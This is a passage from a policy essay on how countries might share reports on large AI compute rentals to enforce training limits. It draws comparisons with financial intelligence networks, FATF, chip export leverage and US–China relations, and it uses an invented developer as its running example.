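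It is also unclear which country's regulator should act. The limit was not breached within Ireland or Canada alone, and no training took place in Switzerland. The agreement would have to name a lead country in advance. The parent's home country is the natural choice, because the people who run the company are likely to be there, but that country's government may be the least willing to punish Larch.

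### Yearly exchange and a central register

Tax authorities had the same difficulty with bank accounts. They could ask another country about a taxpayer, but only if they already suspected the taxpayer had money there. In 2014 the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, adopted the Common Reporting Standard, which made the exchange automatic. Banks ask their customers where they are resident for tax. Once a year they give their own tax authority the name, tax number, balance and income for each account held by a resident of a participating foreign country, and the tax authority forwards the information to that country. If the customer is a company that mainly holds investments, the bank also reports the people who control it. More than 100 countries and territories take part, though the United States has a separate system.

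Under a similar rule for compute, Ireland and Canada would both report Larch's rentals to Switzerland. The Swiss office could add up the two rentals without already suspecting Larch, and the Irish office would not need a lucky find in someone's payment records. The weakness is that the reports could arrive late. Tax authorities have nine months after the end of the calendar year to send their data. On that schedule, if Larch trained its model from January to March 2027, the reports could reach Switzerland as late as the end of September 2028, 18 months after the run finished.

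A year's delay is tolerable for tax because the taxpayer will still owe the money. The home country also has a reason to read the reports it receives, since they may help it collect more tax. With compute, a government may privately welcome the news that its leading developer has passed the limit. Ireland and Canada would not find out unless Switzerland told them.

A central international register would remove the dependence on Switzerland. Every national office would send its compute reports to one body, which would see the Larch total as soon as both contracts were reported. It could also compare the reports with records of who owns chips. Koopmanschap and Barten cite figures from the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that owned them. The remaining 4.5 million would fill more than 300 rentals of Northfield's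 size, so the register would still have many chips to inquire about.

Some uses of compute records would practically require a register. The World Economic Forum's *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* (2026) describes a system in which a regulator would cap the total compute for high-stakes training and issue permits, as governments do for carbon emissions. If a developer had to present a permit before renting chips, and the register deducted each rental from it, the developer could not get extra compute by splitting the rental between countries. Rentals in Ireland and Canada would both count against Larch's permit, provided that both providers recognised it as the same company.

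The drawback is that staff at the register would know the approximate training schedule of every large developer in the world, and one successful spy could steal all of it. Governments would argue over who could work there. The register would also need a rule for what happens after it finds a problem. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* separates verification from enforcement and compares this with the International Atomic Energy Agency, which mainly refers apparent violations to states. The register could likewise alert the countries concerned and leave them to act.

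| | On request | Automatic, once a year | Central register |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing example | Egmont, for financial intelligence | Common Reporting Standard, for tax | None for compute customers |
| Disclosure | One customer at a time, to one partner | All large foreign rentals, to the customer's home country | All large rentals, to one body |
| Speed | Weeks for each answer | Up to 21 months after a rental begins | Days, if national offices report promptly |
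| Finding a customer nobody asked about | Poor | Good, if the provider knows the home country | Very good, if the provider knows the owner |

A network could exchange reports automatically, as tax authorities do, but without a yearly timetable. Tax authorities exchange data on many millions of accounts, so sending it in one batch is convenient. Compute offices would handle perhaps a few hundred contracts and could send each notice within days of signature. Ireland and Canada would then notify Switzerland at the start of Larch's rentals, and the Swiss office would request exact figures only if the ranges suggested a problem.

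This seems the best available compromise. It reveals more than Egmont's method, but only to a customer's home government, which could often get the same information from the company. Because a home government might not report what it finds, the rules should require it to tell the host countries when a customer's total may exceed the limit. The host countries could check on it by matching their own lists from time to time. A central register would still catch more, and would be worth reconsidering if the members came to trust each other or if the limit fell so low that national offices could not handle the number of customers.

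### Joining the network and losing access

An applicant would need a law that makes providers check their customers and report large rentals, an office that can demand the providers' records, and secure storage for foreign reports. Other members could visit to inspect these, as Egmont's sponsors do. They could also test the new office with 50 made-up compute reports, a few of which trace back to one hidden owner, to see whether its analysts find the connection and correctly calculate that owner's total compute.

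Members would have to keep testing each other, partly with test customers. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) warns that self-reporting by developers does not replace outside oversight, and the same is true of reports by providers. Members could also check satellite images, which Koopmanschap and Barten say reliably reveal data centres above about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. If reviewers saw a data centre that large and the country had never reported a customer there, they could ask its office why. Smaller sites are harder to tell apart from ordinary buildings.

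The network would also need a way to decide which members can stay. SCSP proposed giving states twice as many votes in total as companies and other non-state members combined, and dividing the states' votes according to how many leading AI companies each has. That would keep the most important countries interested, but the United States would probably get a very large share of the vote on whether its own office had broken the rules. Trager and colleagues mention reserving board seats for the most advanced countries, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does, and note that deciding by consensus also tends to favour powerful states.

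A better rule for suspensions might be a two-thirds vote that excludes the accused country. At least the decision would not depend on one official's judgment, as it did with Russia in the Egmont Group.

A suspended member could stop receiving reports but still have to send them. Some tax havens already send data under the Common Reporting Standard without receiving any, usually because they have no income tax to collect. A compute network could use the same arrangement as a penalty if an office leaked a foreign report. The office would get no new foreign reports to leak, and a developer could not escape notice by moving its training to the suspended country. However, the suspended government would have little reason to keep sending reports unless it faced consequences for refusing.

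### What could do the work of the grey list

FATF can rely on banks to put pressure on the countries it lists, but no comparable group of companies has to worry about a country's compute reporting. The network's members would have to apply the pressure themselves, and the usual suggestion is to control access to chips. Egan and Heim thought governments could ultimately enforce customer checks by threatening to withhold chip exports, but preferred to start with diplomacy. Heim and colleagues discussed a "club" in which countries get advanced chips only if they meet the oversight standards.

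This would hurt a country that is building data centres to attract foreign customers, but it would not stop the chips already there. A country could ignore the network for a year or two while its existing clusters kept training models, whereas a bank can stop a payment on the day of a listing. Chipmakers might eventually make chips that can be disabled remotely, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* calls the political side of that idea speculative, since many states would refuse to give a foreign government so much power over their infrastructure.

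Members could apply pressure more quickly through the cloud market. Shankar suggested limiting a country's access to cloud computing, but this would mainly hurt countries with few chips of their own, and members would usually be more worried about a country that hosts a lot of compute and fails to report it. They could forbid their own companies to rent compute there. The country's data centres would lose customers within months while still having loans to repay, and their owners might then lobby for better reporting, as bankers in grey-listed countries do. The threat would be weaker against a country whose data centres mostly serve its own developers.

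Trager and colleagues would go further and restrict imports of products that contain AI from uncertified countries. They compare this with aviation, where the United States checks whether other countries meet international safety standards and can ban the airlines of those that don't. To be certified, a country would have to put these import restrictions into its own law. The penalty would then apply by default, and a government that wanted to spare a friendly country would have to act to prevent it. The arrangement could fall apart if a very large market left. Software is also much harder to stop at a border than an aeroplane, because customers can use a foreign model over the internet.

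Insurance looks less promising. Lenders normally expect a new data centre to be insured, so higher premiums in badly supervised countries would raise the cost of building there. But insurers base premiums on the claims they expect to pay, and failing to check who owns a customer does not increase the risk of fire. Insurers would care about such failures only if courts or regulators could make the operator pay for harm caused by a customer's model. Few countries have clear rules on this liability, and insurers would not apply pressure until those rules existed.

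### How much leverage the chip supply gives

The argument for using chips is that few companies make them. The United Nations brief estimates that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures about 90% of the most advanced AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten add that only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits, and only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the fast memory that the chips need. A country that lost access to these suppliers could not replace them in a few years, even with a great deal of money. A factory for leading AI chips would also be too large and complex to hide.

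Factories that operate openly can also weaken the leverage. China is openly developing its own AI chips, and each one that works reduces what other countries can threaten to withhold. Using the threat may speed this up, since it gives a government a strong reason to pay for domestic production. Heim and colleagues acknowledge that the club approach would work only while the United States and its partners kept their lead, and that it could damage the American chip industry. They also note that India, Japan and the United Kingdom are exploring building more of their own computing capacity, which could make them less interested in common rules.

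The United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan are also the small group of states that hold the leverage. They could press Malaysia or Brazil to report its customers, but no state outside the group could press the United States, which hosts more of the largest data centres than any other country. FATF has a milder version of this problem because it does review the United States.

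The way the United States now uses its leverage also does little to encourage reporting. A grey-listed country is told what to fix and comes off the list once it has done so. The American rule of November 2026, by contrast, depends largely on where a customer or its parent has its headquarters. A Chinese developer cannot escape it by being open about its training runs, and China's government has no promise of more chips if it sets up a reporting office. For chips to encourage reporting, the countries that supply them would have to publish their requirements and restore supply to any country that complies, even one they dislike for other reasons.

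The threat of losing chips could probably persuade many of the countries that import them and rent them out to join, at least for the next few years. It is much less likely to persuade China, and it can't be used against the United States. A reporting network would be better placed to use this period than schemes that need new hardware, because providers already keep the records it would exchange and governments could begin with today's chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate that meters built into chips would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. By then, more countries may be making their own chips.

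## Whether rival states would share compute reports

Threats over chips are unlikely to bring China into a reporting network and can't bring in the United States, so each would have to want to join. Financial intelligence sharing is only a partial guide to whether they would. When India's FIU asked seven foreign FIUs about the unregistered currency broker, none of their governments had an obvious reason to protect the broker. But a government that receives a compute report might want to protect the company it describes, because the government is proud of the company, has subsidised it, or has hired it to build the model in question.

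### When the suspect is the government

Governments would have very different reasons to answer a question about a training run, depending on who was behind it.

| Who is training the model | What its home government probably wants | Closest case in finance |
|---|---|---|
| A criminal group renting chips under a false name | To stop it | An ordinary money launderer |
| A private company hiding a run from its own government | To stop it, or to keep the model | A bank hiding transactions from its regulator |
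| A leading national developer, with official approval | To protect it | A state-owned company paying bribes abroad |
| A military or intelligence agency | To keep it secret | A government evading UN sanctions |

FIUs deal mostly with cases like the first. In the last, the office that ought to send the report works for the suspect.

Another difficulty is that a training run can be entirely domestic. A financial intelligence unit making an Egmont request has to explain how the case is linked to the country receiving it. If a Texan company trains a model in Texas with no foreign customer involved, an exchange modelled on Egmont would give American officials no reason to tell Beijing. The same goes for a Chinese company training in China. To watch each other's largest runs, the two governments would have to report their own developers to each other, which is closer to arms control than to financial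 intelligence sharing.

Rival states have exchanged sensitive military data before. Under the New START treaty, in force from 2011, the United States and Russia exchanged figures on their nuclear forces twice a year and let each other inspect their bases. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, a year into its full-scale war in Ukraine, and the treaty expired in February 2026. The exchange worked for about a decade because the two sides had agreed on limits and could use satellites and inspectors to check much of what the other reported. The United States and China have not agreed on any limit for AI training.

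### China's place in FATF and outside Egmont

China has been a member of FATF since 2007, according to FATF's *China*. It therefore lets foreign assessors examine its laws and accepts public ratings from a body that also includes the United States. But FATF's *Mutual Evaluation Report of the People's Republic of China* (2019) found that China had still not joined the Egmont Group. China had applied in 2005 but attached conditions, and FATF's standards call for applications to be unconditional.

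Taiwan is the most likely reason China has not joined the Egmont Group. Taiwan's FIU is already a member, and Egmont called it "FIU Taiwan" when awarding it the 2026 prize for the best case. China considers Taiwan part of its territory and usually accepts it in international bodies only as "Chinese Taipei", the name FATF uses in its evaluation. A compute network would face the same dispute immediately, because most of the world's advanced AI chips come from Taiwan and Taiwanese sales records would be very useful to it. Agreeing on a name might solve the problem, as it did in the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC), where both are members.

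The structure of China's FIU was also an obstacle. Egmont members must have a centralised unit, according to *Egmont Group Financial Intelligence Units*, a page by FinCEN, the American FIU. China split the work between a national analysis centre, a bureau of the central bank and the bank's 36 provincial branches. Each branch kept its findings in a database that the other offices couldn't open, and needed its president's signature to send a case to the police. FATF thought this arrangement might limit the FIU's independence.

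AML Intelligence (2020) reported that China had still not applied unconditionally to join Egmont. FATF then raised its rating for China's FIU from partially to largely compliant (*China's progress in strengthening measures to tackle money laundering and terrorist financing*, 2021). That rating allows for minor shortcomings, so it does not mean that China has joined Egmont. There is no public sign that it has, although its status in late 2026 is unconfirmed.

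### How China exchanges financial intelligence

China exchanges information outside the Egmont Group. By 2018 its national centre had signed agreements with about 50 foreign FIUs and built its own secure system for sending them messages. It exchanges information with an FIU only if the two have a formal agreement.

Foreign authorities told FATF that the centre took one to four months on average to answer non-urgent requests, though it answered Asia-Pacific countries faster. Four months is longer than Northfield's whole rental. The centre also left some requests unanswered without explanation.

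The centre answered questions much more often than it asked them. China's justice ministry also made little use of formal channels to pursue money laundering. Only 14 of the 155 requests for legal assistance it sent between 2012 and mid-2018 concerned that crime. FATF thought China was asking for less help than its risks called for, and a country that seldom asks for help is under little pressure from reciprocity to give it.

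China relies on direct arrangements with the United States. An agreement on legal assistance has been in force since 2001, and the two countries' FIUs signed a memorandum of understanding in 2015. In 2024 the US Treasury and China's central bank set up regular exchanges on money laundering. These arrangements do not require China to join a group that includes Taiwan, but there is little public information about how much the two countries share through them.

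The leaders of China and the United States at least describe their cooperation against crime as a success. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026) reports that when the two met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, President Xi Jinping praised joint work against drugs and online fraud, and President Trump mentioned progress on fentanyl. Diplomatic praise is weak evidence of results, but the examples they chose were crimes by private people whom neither government has much reason to protect.

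China's ratings were worse in some areas that affected the state's interests. In 2019 its rules did not cover the risks posed by domestic officials' accounts, which FATF considered a significant weakness in a country with serious corruption and large state-owned companies. China also gave FATF too little information to show how far it was enforcing financial sanctions on Iran, an important trading partner. FATF's *China's progress in strengthening measures to tackle money laundering and terrorist financing* (2022) records an improvement in China's rules on such sanctions, but only from non-compliant to partially compliant.

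This is limited evidence that China was protecting state secrets. China also failed on the supervision of lawyers and estate agents, where the state had no obvious secret to keep, and the United States got the same failing marks for those professions in 2016.

FATF still lists China's international cooperation as moderately effective. FATF's new evaluation, scheduled for 2026–27, should be a better guide because a revised Chinese law on money laundering took effect in 2025. No findings from the evaluation are public yet.

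### What fear of AI has produced so far

The best argument that the United States and China would share compute reports is that each might fear a model nobody controls, whoever trained it. A government with that fear would have a reason to warn its rival about a dangerous training run, and perhaps even to admit that one of its own runs had gone wrong. The two countries' talks in 2026 are a first test of this argument.

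In September, the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and set up a channel for serious incidents (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Before the Shenzhen meeting, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he also expected the two sides to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release (*US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

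The incident channel looks a little like Egmont's spontaneous disclosures but has far fewer published rules. Berkowitz found it unclear which incidents would justify using the new channel. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that public statements in mid-November still did not explain who would staff it or what would happen after an alert.

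None of these announcements includes a way for either government to verify what the other side is training. Discussing test methods might help them agree on what makes a model dangerous, but neither would learn how many chips the other's developers were using. Bessent said Trump and Xi also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither government has explained how the pledge will work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

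Fear can also push a government to train faster. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Bessent called American developers' technological lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. If the American and Chinese governments both reason like this, each will want to know what the other is training but be unwilling to reveal its own plans.

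The talks are also tied to other disputes. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes AI discussions held during trade consultations. These consultations give officials a regular occasion to meet, but either side could suspend an exchange of compute reports to gain leverage in a tariff dispute. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

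### Catching people whom neither government authorised

The two governments could more easily cooperate against a private group that was training a dangerous model without either's permission. This would resemble their work against online fraud. But such a group would probably never appear in a report based on a high compute threshold.

At the $2 per chip-hour assumed for Northfield, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would cost about $140 million. Very few criminal groups could pay that, and any that did would have trouble explaining where the money came from. A model trained on biological data might be dangerous at 10²³ FLOP, the lower threshold in President Biden's revoked order. A run of that size would cost about $140,000 and need about 32 of Northfield's chips for 90 days.

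Many private groups could afford 32 chips, but so could thousands of universities and companies, and the provider can't see what data they use. Reporting all of them to a rival government would expose a great deal of legitimate research while revealing very little about criminals.

The offices would have to act on suspicion, as FIUs do. If a provider found that a customer had used stolen payment cards and a false company registration to rent chips, its national office could warn the other country about them. The message would need to include only the names used, the registration number and the reason for suspicion. Neither government would have to disclose anything about its leading developers.

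Countries could also exchange this information through bilateral agreements, as China already does with financial intelligence. Such an agreement would avoid the question of Taiwan's membership, and either government could end it without damaging a larger network. If the United States and China ever start exchanging information on compute customers, a bilateral agreement seems the most plausible way to begin. But it would not verify whether either country was keeping to a training limit.

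### Why either government might refuse

China would have good reason to think that its reports would help American export controls. Bessent, who speaks for the United States on the AI dialogue, runs the Treasury, which includes the country's FIU. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Treasury and the National Security Council also wrote the November rule on overseas data centres. A report sent to the American FIU would therefore go to a department that had just helped decide which Chinese companies should lose access to chips.

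A rule of prior consent could forbid using a report for export controls without the sender's permission. But if a Chinese developer lost the compute it rented in Malaysia a month after China sent a report, China could not tell whether the report had led to the loss, because American officials might have learned about the rental from the data centre.

The day after the November rule became public, China's Commerce Ministry warned of unspecified countermeasures if the United States acted unilaterally, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026). The warning suggests that the subject is sensitive, but the ministry was objecting to one country's restrictions. It does not prove that China would reject customer checks under an agreement it had helped to write. Still, the rule has made it riskier for Chinese companies to be identified, because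 a data centre that recognises one as a large customer may need an American licence to keep serving it.

The dispute did not stop the leaders from meeting in Shenzhen two days later. Governments can evidently keep talking about AI while they fight over chips. It is less clear whether they would hand over customer records during such a fight.

The United States would have its own trade secrets to protect, since even a short notice about a leading American developer could help a Chinese competitor guess when the developer's next model was coming. If the notice named the data centre, spies and hackers would know which site to target.

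Personal details would be dangerous for some people too. Between 2014 and 2016 China brought back 2,566 people who had fled abroad, mostly through campaigns such as "Skynet" and "Fox Hunting". Chinese officials told FATF's assessors that they had "convinced (or persuaded)" some people to return. American prosecutors have accused people working for "Fox Hunting" of harassing Chinese emigrants in the United States. A developer's founder who had left China might reasonably object to an American office sending Beijing a report that included their home address. Restricting reports to company details would reduce this risk but make it harder to discover that two companies had the same owner.

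### Missing records and unequal benefits

Suppose China sent the United States a list of large compute customers, and American officials knew of a developer that was not on it. They might suspect China of hiding a government programme, but the developer might also be missing because the Chinese office did not know who controlled it.

In 2017 China had more than nine million companies on a list for breaking registration requirements. Officials had failed to reach over a million of them through their listed contacts, yet only 28 companies had lost their registration for giving false information. FATF rated China's effectiveness on company ownership as low and concluded that China's general inability to share ownership information held back cooperation. The shell-company experiment suggested that American records could be poor too.

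An allied office could phone to ask why a company was missing from the list, and would probably believe an innocent explanation. A rival might treat the same omission as evidence of cheating. Satellite images and chip sales could show that a large cluster existed, but not whether it was left off the list deliberately.

The exchange might also offer each side too little to justify these risks. Chinese companies have rented chips in South-East Asia, so under the rule that sends each report to the customer's home government, China would mainly receive reports from third countries about companies it could already question at home. The United States would receive very few reports from China, because few leading American developers are likely to train their models there.

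American policy is further reducing the number of such reports. Bessent said after the summit that remote access "has been curtailed". He also said China had ordered few of the Nvidia H200 chips it could buy under licence because it was trying to develop its own, though he thought it was probably many years behind. If Chinese developers train more at home on Chinese chips, reports on foreign customers will contain less information about them.

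The United States and China seem unlikely to exchange compute reports routinely for now. An agreed limit on training would improve the chances, because each government would get something valuable in return for its reports. Without a limit, the two governments are more likely to exchange incident alerts and occasional warnings about private suspects.

### Tracing customers without China's help

A network of allies could still detect when a customer based outside it exceeds the limit. Suppose Larch, the invented developer that rents chips in Ireland and Canada, had its parent company in China instead of Switzerland. Reports sent to the home government would then go outside the network. Ireland and Canada could instead send their reports to each other, and would find that Larch's two rentals together exceeded the limit.

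They could also act on what they found, because both data centres would be under their laws. They could order the providers to suspend the rentals while regulators questioned Larch. China's refusal to cooperate would make it harder to learn who owned the company, but it would not prevent the suspension.

Members should therefore have a separate rule for customers whose parent company is outside the network, and send reports on them to every member that hosts large data centres. This would reveal more about the customer, so members would have to agree in advance which offices could receive the reports and how they could use them.

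Governments already do some of this tracing, case by case. Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company, rents computing power to Chinese companies from data centres in South-East Asia. American officials suspect it of diverting advanced Nvidia chips to China, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). The Commerce Department began investigating in 2024, asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025, and inspected Megaspeed's sites with Singapore's police that June. Singapore has also investigated possible false declarations about servers that passed through the country to Malaysia.

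Compute reports could have given officials in Singapore and Malaysia the names of Megaspeed's large customers without their having to wait for a criminal inquiry, though tracing every server would still have required shipping records and inspections. The American rule now requires data centres that serve large customers like these to identify them, so many of the records should exist. Singapore and Malaysia still have no agreed procedure for collecting those records themselves and exchanging them.

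They might not want one that mainly served Washington. Both countries trade heavily with China, and a government that passed on the names of Chinese customers would have to consider how Beijing might respond. Even the United States can hold back enforcement for diplomatic reasons. Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have delayed restrictions on Megaspeed to avoid a "blow up" in relations with China.

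Singapore and Malaysia would find it easier to join if the network reported large customers from every country, including American ones, and checked them against the same limit. This would also give China a better reason to join later. If members reported only Chinese customers and passed the names to American export officials, China could fairly describe the network as a tool of export control.

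China's absence from a compute exchange would still matter more than its absence from Egmont does. When money passes through a country outside Egmont, investigators may lose part of the trail, but banks in other countries often have records of the payments before and after. A developer with enough chips, however, can complete a training run in one country. If that country were China, the allies might see the data center by satellite, but they would receive no report on who was using it or how large the model was.
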